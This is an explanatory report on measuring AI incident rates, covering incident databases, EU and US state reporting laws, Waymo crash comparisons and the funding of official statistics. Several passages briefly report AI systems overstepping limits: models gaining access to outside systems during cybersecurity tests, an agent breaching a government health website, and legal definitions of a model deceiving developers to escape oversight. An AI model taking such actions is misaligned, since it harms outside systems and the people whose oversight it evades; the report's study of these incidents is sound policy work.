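Which incidents are added depends partly on what the editors look for. Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led the editors to search for older cases there. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

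Incidents that count equally can also involve very different amounts of harm. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and the database counts that as one incident, the same as a scammer's fake picture of a missing puppy.

The OECD's monitor is automated. It uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then labels each event an incident if harm occurred, or a hazard if harm plausibly could occur. The OECD's total was about 14,857 in mid-May 2026 and about 18,935 six months later, nearly twelve times as many as in the AI Incident Database.

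The hazards explain some of that difference. Entries from November 2026 in the OECD's *AIM* include a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, so 18,935 is not a count of injuries or losses. The OECD also notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share would fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, so it is weak evidence about the rate per use.

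Collecting incidents from the news produces predictable biases. Reporters cover deaths, famous companies and new kinds of failure, but not familiar errors such as a chatbot giving another wrong answer about a drug dose. Reporting delays also vary by type of incident. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents involving autonomous vehicles took an average of 170 days to be reported, whereas the median delay for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) has been one day since 2021. Recent months can therefore look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have not been reported yet.

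Developers could correct some of these biases because they hold much fuller records of their own systems. However, outsiders cannot study those records when companies keep them private, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Even shared records might not be comparable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident.

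Researchers sometimes substitute a rough proxy for exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, or bookmarks, that programmers had given eight popular projects on the software site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. Stars reflect a tool's popularity among programmers, but they don't measure how many fakes people make with it, since someone who makes 10,000 fakes may never give it a star.

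Abraham and colleagues accept that such data cannot produce exact rates. They suggest that expert panels place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", much as health agencies described the stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. This could help a regulator that must act on poor data. In their demonstration with cars, however, they assumed that companies rarely make their vehicles less safe. This assumption let them identify when new fleets arrived, but it ruled out much of what a regulator would want an incident rate to detect.

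### What companies must report by law

Three laws require, or will soon require, some AI companies to report serious incidents to governments. None asks for the amount of use.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Providers must report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Companies that don't report these incidents can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

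Reports go to national market surveillance authorities, or to the EU's AI Office for the systems it supervises. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these now include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A separate part of the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

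Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so companies will probably have little to report under it before those dates.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Both laws define frontier models by the very large amount of computing used to train them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists four kinds of incident: injury or death after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic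 risk", and a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California defines a critical safety incident in essentially the same way.

The reporting forms are short. Each state asks for the date of the event, why it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the texts on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries.

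| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Serious harm or rights breaches linked to a high-risk system | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
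| Who sees it | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other parts of government | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other parts of government |
| Is exposure required? | No | No | No |
| Current dates | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | In force since January 2026; first summary due 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; first summary due in 2028 |

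These laws serve more to alert authorities than to produce statistics. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning, accountability and prompt corrective action among the purposes of Article 73, and an authority can pursue all of them without knowing how often the system is used. The same is true of Australia's planned AI regulator. According to the OECD, it will require rapid incident reporting, a plan that followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website.

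Because the thresholds in the two state laws are so high, California's first summary may contain few incidents or none. Even a count of zero would be informative if the number of sessions were known. If no incident occurs in n sessions, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Zero incidents in a billion sessions would rule out a rate above 3 per billion, while zero in ten million would rule out only a rate above 300 per billion. Both limits hold only if someone would have noticed any incident.

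### Driverless cars

California requires companies testing driverless cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues used those records to check the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never recorded more than four car incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. When they used each series to classify which phase of risk the cars were in, the two classifications matched in 15 percent of months, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

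Part of the mismatch probably arises because the database also includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, a regulator relying on the news would have missed most of the California crashes.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of car incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the counts. Their data are too sparse to establish this, because if the rate had no trend, a change at least that large would still have appeared by chance about 27 percent of the time.

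The best evidence on rates comes from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Waymo reported that its cars drove 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been in the same conditions.

In an earlier study covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from official data, dividing police-reported crashes by the states' estimates of how far people drive. A fair comparison also has to account for where and when the cars drive. Waymo (2023) listed road type, traffic, weather and time of day among the relevant factors.

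Detection also differs, because a driverless car's sensors can record every bump, while people often settle minor crashes without calling the police. If people had 3 injury crashes per million miles but the police recorded only 2, a driverless fleet with 0.54 would have a rate 82 percent below the true human rate and 73 percent below the recorded one. Undercounting of that size would change the estimate, but the fleet would still be safer than human drivers.

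The evidence is thinner for the worst crashes. Over the same distance, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. It was driving more than 4 million miles a week and estimated that it was preventing one such crash every eight days. Those figures imply that human drivers would have had about 40 serious crashes over the whole distance and that Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 98 percent.

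Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2024. Even if no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash in 170 million miles, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates above about 1.8 per 100 million, which is higher than the human rate.

Waymo analyses its own record and chooses the comparison group and the outcomes to emphasise. Outside scrutiny limits how far it could mislead. Peer reviewers have examined the research, some of it done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and federal safety authorities receive its crash reports, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo also publishes its mileage by city, but outsiders still depend on the company for detailed figures on when and where its cars drove. Analysts quoted by Quartz noted that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance.

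A crash rate omits some harms. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and others that drove into closed construction zones. For such harms, the news-based database is more useful than the official series, because people have to discover a type of harm before they can define and count it.

The public pays for most of the data on human drivers used in the comparison. Police officers write crash reports as part of their jobs, and states maintain the records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration funds the national census of fatal crashes and gives states grants to improve their data. State transport departments estimate mileage from traffic counts, partly with federal highway money, some of it from fuel taxes. Driverless car companies pay to log their own miles and file their own reports, but Waymo got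 its human baseline almost free. A chatbot company wanting to compare its medical advice with a doctor's would find no comparable public record of how often doctors' advice harms people.

### Harms that nobody notices

An AI agent can do something wrong on a website without anyone realising, whereas a car crash usually leaves damage and at least one person who knows about it. Suppose an agent submits a false tip to a police website, the site marks it as spam, and the developer discovers it only two months later. Any count of such incidents made during those two months would omit it, even if the developer had a complete log of the agent's actions.

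How many incidents a company finds depends on how hard it looks, and a company that doesn't look could report zero. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records when it disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

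Those searches also show how much the choice of denominator matters. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while the same four divided by the 141,000 cybersecurity records would be about one in 35,000. Neither figure is a proper rate, because the two reviews had different scopes. The smaller denominator is closer to the definition of exposure, since most of the other transcripts probably gave the model little chance to attack anyone. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. One model attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, and Anthropic counted these as a single incident.

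Companies and regulators can estimate the chance of detection. A developer could plant 100 known failures in its logs and see how many its monitors catch. If they catch 40, the chance of detection is about 40% for failures of that kind, and 20 real detections would suggest about 50 real incidents. Another method, which epidemiologists use to count hidden populations, compares two independent searches. If one finds 60 incidents, the other finds 40, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20, or 120. But both searches will tend to find the most conspicuous cases, so the true total is likely higher.

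### Objections to publishing exposure

AI providers' usage records contain most of what a regulator would need to calculate exposure, but companies have reasons to keep them private. Detailed figures could reveal which products are failing or which markets a company is entering. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing annual figures in broad bands. If a band showed only that a product had between one and two billion sessions, its incident rate would be uncertain by a factor of two, but with no session figure at all, nobody could calculate a rate. Industry totals would protect companies less where only two sell a type of product, because each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

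Publishing usage figures is less of a privacy problem than it first appears. A provider can count sessions without reading them. Sorting sessions into medical or legal uses requires software to examine what people wrote, but the provider can still publish only totals. Finding harmful incidents is more intrusive, because someone may have to read a conversation to decide whether it contributed to an injury. Companies that already investigate incidents face this problem whether or not they publish usage figures.

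Companies also fear that their own records of harm could help people sue them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) advises companies to turn incidents into engineering improvements without increasing their liability. This could make products safer, but it would leave the public with no figures.

McGregor has also argued against such secrecy in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, saying that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Careful companies therefore have a shared reason to want disclosure, but each would still prefer its competitors to go first. A legal duty to disclose that applied to every company would remove that problem.

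McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because governments have long experience of coordinating data on software vulnerabilities and would face less political resistance. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security is politically sensible, but it would leave out most of the harms that chatbots and medical tools cause when nobody is attacking them. With voluntary reporting, the share of incidents reported would also differ between companies, so the company that reports most openly could look the most dangerous.

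The remaining objection is that nobody has agreed on a unit of use for AI. Miles are an imperfect unit for driving too, because the risks of a mile differ between motorways and city centres, and researchers handle this by comparing similar roads. AI products differ more from one another than roads do, so each kind needs its own unit.

For chatbots, the best general unit for incident rates is the conversation, because it is easy to count and most bad answers occur within one. Some harms, such as encouraging a person's delusions, build up over weeks, so monthly users are a more useful unit for them. If 20,000 people have a million conversations and ten of them come to harm, the rate is 1 per 100,000 conversations but 1 per 2,000 people. Providers should report both rates and show heavy users separately.

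Providers should measure agent use by the number of tasks in which the agent could change something outside a closed test environment, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. They should also report the number of such actions, because agents are taking on longer tasks. If one action in 100,000 causes harm and the average task grows from 20 actions to 200, the rate of harm per task rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, even though each action is as safe as before.

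For medical tools, the natural unit is the patient or the procedure. Counting images would make a scanner that takes 200 pictures of each patient look far safer than one that takes two. Which patients to count depends on the harm. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, and misses ten of the cancers. That is one missed cancer per 1,000 people screened, but only the 100 people with cancer could have been harmed this way, and the tool missed one in ten of them.

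## How official statistics are funded and protected

A published inflation rate is a public good, as a published AI incident rate would be, but inflation rates have been available for decades. Taxpayers fund them, and the law gives the agencies that produce them powers and protections that companies and universities lack.

### How the arrangement works

Taxes fund official statistics, which stops people from free-riding by claiming not to need them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a budget of $704 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the American Statistical Association's *Bureau of Labor Statistics*. That is about $2 per American, but no single user would pay the full amount for figures on jobs and prices.

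Even when taxes fund statistics, governments must still decide how much to spend. The benefits are spread so thinly that few voters notice a cut, and governments may notice missing data only in a crisis. *2026 Midyear Update*, a review of US statistical agencies (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), reports that budgets rose after the Great Recession to fill gaps such as the lack of frequent data on service industries. Across nine agencies, budgets then lost 19 percent of their purchasing power between 2009 and 2026.

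Funding a survey also doesn't ensure that people will answer it. Answering takes up the respondent's time and benefits everyone else, so people free-ride on answering surveys as well as on funding them. Governments therefore make some surveys compulsory. In the United States, these include the census and the Annual Business Survey, which has questions for firms about AI. The monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate is voluntary, and so is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which provides quicker data on firms' AI use.

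Agencies promise confidentiality in return for answers. A firm would have good reason to lie if it expected a tax inspector to see its form, so US law lets agencies use the answers only for statistics and makes it a crime for staff to reveal them. Agencies must also prevent readers from working out one firm's answer from a published table. They can withhold a figure, merge it into a broader category or add a small random amount to it. Adding random amounts lets an agency publish more detail, but the Department of Commerce barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using this method in June 2026, according to Pierson and colleagues.

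Common definitions let people combine one agency's figures with another's. The US chief statistician, an official in the White House budget office, sets standards for matters such as industry codes. Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician, writes that many of these standards came only after agencies had collected inconsistent data (Potok (2024), in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*).

The same thing may be happening with AI. *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, by Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg, reports that Texas used a new industry code for AI in 2024 and found just 298 firms with 1,021 workers. Their own method, which follows people from publicly funded AI research into private jobs, suggested that such research affects more than 36 million American workers. Comparing one state with the whole country explains only a small part of the gap,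 and the rest comes from what each method counts as AI.

Agencies also announce release dates in advance. A government therefore can't hold back bad unemployment figures until after an election, and investors know when to expect numbers that move markets. The White House budget office includes seven Bureau of Labor Statistics releases among the most influential for national financial markets, according to COPAFS's *The Importance of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics*. An AI company that publishes usage figures, by contrast, can choose when to release them or stop publishing them altogether.

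Fixed dates would achieve little if politicians could change the numbers. A 2018 US law and a later regulation require government departments to let their statistical agencies set their own quality standards and decide what is fit to publish. Pierson and colleagues think the Commerce Department's order on random amounts undermines those rules.

### Canada's voluntary census

In 2010 Canada kept most of this arrangement but gave up compulsion for its detailed census questions. Until 2006, one household in five had to fill in a long census form about work, education, ethnic origin and housing. The government objected to threatening people with penalties for refusing to answer such questions, so it kept the short form compulsory but replaced the long one with a voluntary National Household Survey, which went to about three households in ten.

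Statistics Canada expected a 50 percent response rate once the form became voluntary, compared with 94 percent if it had stayed compulsory, according to datalibre.ca's *census vs voluntary survey response rate estimates* (2010). The agency had little evidence for the lower figure. Post, one of its methodologists, explains in *Evaluating Data Quality in a Large Voluntary Survey* (2013) that the agency had designed its field tests for a compulsory survey, so it had no data from which to predict a voluntary response.

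| | 2006 long form | 2011 National Household Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Households asked | About 20% | About 30% |
| Response rate | 94% | 69%, or 77% weighted |
| Share of all households that answered | About 19% | About 21% |
| Municipalities withheld for poor quality | Very few | 1,128 of 4,567 |

The two response rates for 2011 differ because the agency concentrated its follow-up on a sample of the households that had not replied. Suppose 600 of 1,000 households reply at once, and interviewers pursue 200 of the other 400 and persuade 100 of them. The unweighted response rate is 70 percent. But each of those 100 also represents one of the 200 households that interviewers did not pursue, so the weighted rate is 80 percent.

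A government minister defended the survey in Parliament by saying that the response was well above the 50 percent target and that more households had answered than in 2006, according to openparliament.ca. Both statements were true, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If poor households are less likely to answer than others, a survey of ten times as many households will underrepresent them just as much.

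Statisticians can correct for such differences if they know something about the people who didn't answer. Statistics Canada knew a good deal about them because they had still completed the compulsory short form. It matched 73 percent of the people in the 2011 census to their records from 2006, so it could compare the 2006 answers of people who responded to the voluntary survey with those of people who didn't. Most of the differences Post reports were small after the agency adjusted its results. The survey overestimated the number of people born in Canada by 0.3 percent and underestimated the number born in the United Kingdom and Ireland by 1 percent. But it overestimated the number born in the Philippines by 8.1 percent, and the agency did not know why.

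The damage was much worse in small places. Statistics Canada withheld standard results for areas where non-response reached 50 percent, because it found that bias became unacceptable at that level. The municipalities with published results contained 96.6 percent of the people the survey was meant to cover, according to Statistics Canada's *Data dissemination for NHS standard products*. In Saskatchewan, though, the agency published results for only 57 percent of municipalities. These gaps mattered little for national policy, but a small town planning a school or a clinic could lose its only detailed figures.

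The change also made it harder to compare results over time. Statistics Canada's *Data quality assessment and indicators* warns that nobody can be certain whether a difference from 2006 reflects a real change or a change in who answered. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Pseudo Census*, the agency also said its new low-income figures were not comparable with those from earlier censuses.

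In *Response Bias in Voluntary Surveys*, Nield and Nordstrom (2016) compared individual records from the 2011 survey with those from three compulsory censuses. They concluded that the 2011 survey under-represented high earners and young people and over-represented women and married people. This is weaker evidence than Post's, because they used unweighted records. The agency's adjustments would have corrected some of these differences, since it knew everyone's age, sex and marital status from the short form and also used tax records. The share of adults recorded as married rose from 48 to 59 percent in five years, a jump so large that a change in how the files classified unmarried couples may explain part of it.

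Canada's voluntary survey cost C$22 million more than the form it replaced, according to Yalnizyan in *national household survey provides blurred look at housing*. The larger sample and extra follow-up probably account for most of the difference.

A new Canadian government restored the compulsory long-form census in November 2015, and almost 98 percent of the households that received it in 2016 responded. This recovery is strong evidence that the response rate had fallen because the form was voluntary. If Canadians had become less willing to answer questions, the rate would not have rebounded within five years. Publicity about the dispute may have helped a little.

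Post also pointed out that the agency could measure the bias in 2011 only because it had compulsory data from 2006. If it had run another voluntary survey in 2016, it would have had no compulsory long-form data from 2011 to compare it with. A voluntary survey can therefore look reliable for a while because statisticians are still correcting it with earlier compulsory data.

The dispute also tested the agency's independence. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, resigned in 2010 after ministers suggested that a voluntary survey could replace a compulsory one. One witness told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the chief statistician should be the only person in government who comments on statistical methods, and should be required to do so publicly. Such a rule would have made it harder for the government to present the census change as a technical one, though the government could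 still have made the change.

### Putting a price on official figures

Few countries have tried to work out what a census is worth. Carl Bakker's *Valuing the Census* (2014), published by New Zealand's statistics office, estimated how much worse decisions would be without census and population figures in their main uses, such as sharing out health funding. It put the net benefit at about NZ$1 billion over 25 years, after discounting future benefits, or about NZ$5 for every dollar spent.

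The method applies the value-of-information approach to many decisions at once, and the hardest part is guessing what people would do without the figures. Better population figures also shift health money between districts. The country gains only if the money does more good in its new district than in its old one, and estimating that difference takes a lot of judgement. The statistics office also had an obvious interest in a high estimate.

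Even so, a net gain of NZ$5 per dollar spent implies NZ$6 of benefits, so the census would still have covered its cost if the true benefits were a fifth of the estimate. That is reasonable evidence that New Zealand needed good population figures, but weaker evidence that a traditional census was the best way to get them. In 2025 the government decided to replace the census with administrative records and smaller surveys from 2030.

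Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate the value of public trust in official figures. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and claimed that the job figures were "rigged". Bloom and colleagues note that the administration has never presented evidence of this. They compared an index of economic policy uncertainty, which counts relevant newspaper articles, for the week before the dismissal and the week starting that day. The index rose, and they used earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy to convert the increase into about $20 billion of lost output. They concluded that trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every dollar of the bureau's budget.

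This estimate deserves less confidence than New Zealand's. The same week brought a weak jobs report and new tariffs, either of which could have raised uncertainty, and the conversion of uncertainty into lost output relies on past episodes that may have been quite different. Erica Groshen is also a former commissioner of the bureau. The result suggests that political interference can cost far more than the statistics themselves. It doesn't mean that another dollar for the bureau would produce $25, because the dismissal did not change its budget.

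A government can't use any of these figures to determine how much to spend on AI measurement. A census informs decisions that governments already make every year, such as where to send health funding, but governments don't yet make many of the decisions that AI measurements would inform.

### Questions that another agency pays for

An agency that needs a new figure can pay another agency to add questions to an existing survey instead of building its own. The sponsor pays for testing the questions, the extra space on the form and the analysis, while the other agency supplies the sample, the legal powers and the staff. If a survey costs $30 million to run and an extra page adds $1 million, a sponsor can get answers from hundreds of thousands of firms for a thirtieth of the cost of running its own.

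The 2019 Annual Business Survey was the first official American survey to ask firms about AI in general. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation, runs the survey jointly with the Census Bureau, and the two worked together to add the AI questions. The centre wanted data on innovation, and the bureau already had a register of employers and the power to require them to answer. The first results covered 2016 to 2018, several years before ChatGPT was released.

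Questions paid for in this way depend on the sponsor. A science agency cares more about invention than about layoffs, and it may drop its questions if its budget shrinks or its interests change. Government agencies can also free-ride on one another. The labour department, the central bank and the tax authority would all benefit from a good question on AI, but each may prefer to wait for another agency to pay for it.

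Potok found that, as of 2023, the federal statistical agencies had no money specifically for developing standard methods to measure AI's effects on workers and the economy. A 2019 executive order told agencies to support AI research, train workers and release government data, but it included no funding for measuring the results. A month earlier, the president had signed a law requiring agencies to build up their capacity to evaluate programmes. Executive orders on AI in 2020 and 2023 had no provisions on statistical measurement either.

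The Census Bureau and the science statistics centre spent some of their general budgets on AI questions, and by the end of 2023 the bureau was asking firms about AI every two weeks. But when an agency pays for a new subject from its general budget, it has to take the money from something else. The Senate's AI workforce bill would repeat the problem by requiring new survey questions without providing new money for them.

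### The present strain

American agencies are taking on AI with fewer people. Pierson and colleagues collected the figures below on four that would matter for measuring it.

| Agency | Possible role in measuring AI | Staff, 2024 to mid-2026 | Budget after inflation, 2009 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms' use of AI | −19% | −9%, for its regular surveys |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs, pay and prices | −20% | −21% |
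| Bureau of Economic Analysis | AI's contribution to output | −21% | −15% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | What people know and can do | −88% | −10% |

Congress has kept statistical budgets higher than the administration wanted. For 2026, the president asked for an 8 percent cut at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Congress raised its budget by 0.6 percent to about $708 million, which was still a small cut after inflation. The president then asked for a 5.7 percent cut for 2027. But approval by Congress doesn't guarantee that the money is spent. For 2025, Congress approved about $315 million for the education statistics centre, but by spring 2026 the education department and the White House budget office had agreed to spend only $154 million of it.

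In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo and dropped 350 detailed producer price indexes, according to Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025). The Trump administration also closed two panels of outside experts who advised the statistical agencies. That autumn, the government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting the data for October's unemployment rate, so the series has no figure for that month.

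Falling response rates add to the problem by reducing data quality and raising costs (Groshen 2026). The response rate for the household survey behind the unemployment rate fell to 64 percent in November 2025, lower than during the pandemic. The rate for a survey of farmers' planting plans fell to 38 percent in March 2026. The agriculture department plans to enlarge the sample for its next big acreage survey by about 35 percent, much as Canada tried in 2011. The larger sample would reduce random error by about 14 percent but do nothing about farmers who refuse to answer because they distrust the department.

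GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended in 2026 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish an assessment of how non-response affects its employer survey and find new ways to get outside advice on its jobs data. The bureau generally agreed. Publishing the assessment would cost much less than enlarging the sample, and users would know how far to trust the figures in the meantime.

McEntarfer's dismissal showed how little protection the commissioner has. Commissioners serve four-year terms, but the president can remove them sooner. By July 2026, only six of the 13 main statistical agencies had permanent heads, and 12 of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 36 leadership posts were vacant. In August, Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for labour, pressed for a hearing on the vacancies and staff losses (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal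 data under new scrutiny*).

Observers disagree about how much damage American public statistics have suffered. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity*, from September 2026, argues that the United States had already lost its place at the forefront of public statistics because of 15 years of underinvestment, and that the Trump administration has sped up the decline and weakened agencies' independence. The institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, warns that without more money and changes to the surveys, economists will find it harder to understand the labour market promptly. Brookings (2026) still calls the American system the global gold standard and suggests that it could make mistakes and remain among the best. Most agencies have kept to their release schedules, which supports the more optimistic view. But the cuts have fallen on staff and detailed series,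 so the headline figures would probably show the damage last.

Statistics on new subjects are easier to cut than those on old ones, because fewer people depend on them. Potok suggested that the Bureau of Economic Analysis might create a special set of accounts for AI alongside the main national accounts. The bureau has since discontinued a similar set for the digital economy because of budget constraints, and in February 2026 it stopped regularly producing four others.

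### What would work for AI

Official statistics are often too slow for a technology that changes every few months. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that economists took about 13 years to agree on how much information technology had contributed to growth, partly for statistical reasons. The Bureau of Economic Analysis did not count software as an investment until 1999.

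The national accounts still have no line for AI. Highfill and Samuels, who work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, had to estimate its effects by comparing industries that used it heavily with those that didn't. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity and a shift towards younger, less educated workers. The results weakened when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. Because the Census Bureau's AI questions had changed so often, Highfill and Samuels reduced every answer to yes or no and counted firms that had only tested AI as users.

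Agencies can move faster when they have simple questions and already know whom to ask. The Census Bureau developed its fortnightly business survey from one it had launched during the pandemic. In 2026 the Energy Information Administration, which collects energy statistics, was on track to finish 25 pilot studies within the year, including surveys of data centres in ten states.

Mandatory, confidential reporting would suit AI companies' usage records well. Canada's experience with a voluntary household survey suggests that voluntary reporting would work worse for companies than it did for households. When households didn't respond, Statistics Canada could give more weight to similar households that did. But if three AI providers account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of use and the largest refuses to take part, half of all use is missing and no similar company can stand in for it.

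Workplace injuries offer a precedent for incident rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers for their injuries and the total hours their staff worked, then calculates

rate = injuries / hours worked × 200,000

where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A firm with 15 injuries in a million hours has a rate of 3 per 100 workers. Hours worked are the exposure, which the new AI incident laws don't ask for. Employers miss or conceal some injuries, so the counts are too low, but the denominator at least allows people to compare industries and years.

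If a statistical agency learned from a company's confidential answers that the company's product was injuring people, it could not tell a regulator. The government avoids this problem for workplace injuries by having safety inspectors collect their own reports under separate rules. AI would need the same division, with urgent reports going to a body that can act on them and complete counts going to one that can only publish totals. Some companies would have to report the same incident twice.

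Statistical agencies also know more about human baselines than AI researchers tend to assume. The National Center for Education Statistics has long tested large, representative samples of pupils and adults under controlled conditions, and Congress gave it about $193 million for its assessments in 2025. The center could in principle add to its tests some of the tasks that companies give to AI systems. But its work on adults' skills is now inactive, and by July 2026 it had only 12 staff. It would also struggle to test specialists such as radiologists, because their time is expensive and a general sample would include very few of them.

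Testing AI models differs from running surveys. A survey estimates an average, so each respondent matters little and random sampling is the right method. Someone testing whether a model can help build a weapon wants to know the most the model can do, and one success may matter more than a thousand failures. Finding that success takes a lot of computing power, as well as engineers and subject experts who keep trying new approaches. Statistical agencies employ few such people. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, one of the smaller agencies, had 52 employees when Potok wrote, of whom about 33 were statisticians. To take on model testing, agencies would have to compete for engineers with AI companies, which pay far more.

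Potok concluded that statistical agencies could complement but not lead other efforts to measure AI, because they change slowly and few researchers can get access to their confidential data. *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell 2025) reports that the workshop where Potok presented the paper went further and called for a new independent institution. Potok is right about model testing but too pessimistic about measuring AI use and its effects on jobs, because no outside body could match the Census Bureau's register of employers or its power to make them answer.

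## Who pays for AI measurement today

Taxpayers fund most measurement of firms and households, but AI developers carry out most of the published testing of AI models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, examined 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report tests and known risks. It traced every evaluation to the organisation responsible and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were the developers' own and about 166 were by outsiders, or roughly two per card.

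The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some received funding from developers they help evaluate. Most of the evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap is expected by chance with so few evaluators, but the study found significantly more concentration than random allocation would produce.

Counting evaluations doesn't show how much anyone spent. A multiple-choice test that runs overnight and a month's work by a team of experts each count as one evaluation. It can also be hard to attribute an evaluation to one organization. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in a project with OpenAI. If OpenAI reports its own model's score on FrontierMath, OpenAI ran the test but Epoch AI wrote it.

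The study could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, names its main donors on its website but gives few amounts. Its staff treat some funding information as confidential, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Some of its donors are pooled funds that pass on other people's money.

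Undisclosed money could make funding less or more concentrated than it looks. Suppose evaluators disclose $10 million, $8 million of it from one funder, and receive another $10 million that they don't disclose. That funder's true share would be 40 percent if the undisclosed money came from many small donors, but 90 percent if the funder gave all of it through pooled funds.

### The main payers

| Payer | What the money measures | Who sees the results |
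|---|---|---|
| UK government, through its AI Security Institute | What models can do and how well their safeguards hold | The public sees some; developers receive findings they can act on |
| US government, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | What models can do, under voluntary agreements with developers | The public sees some |
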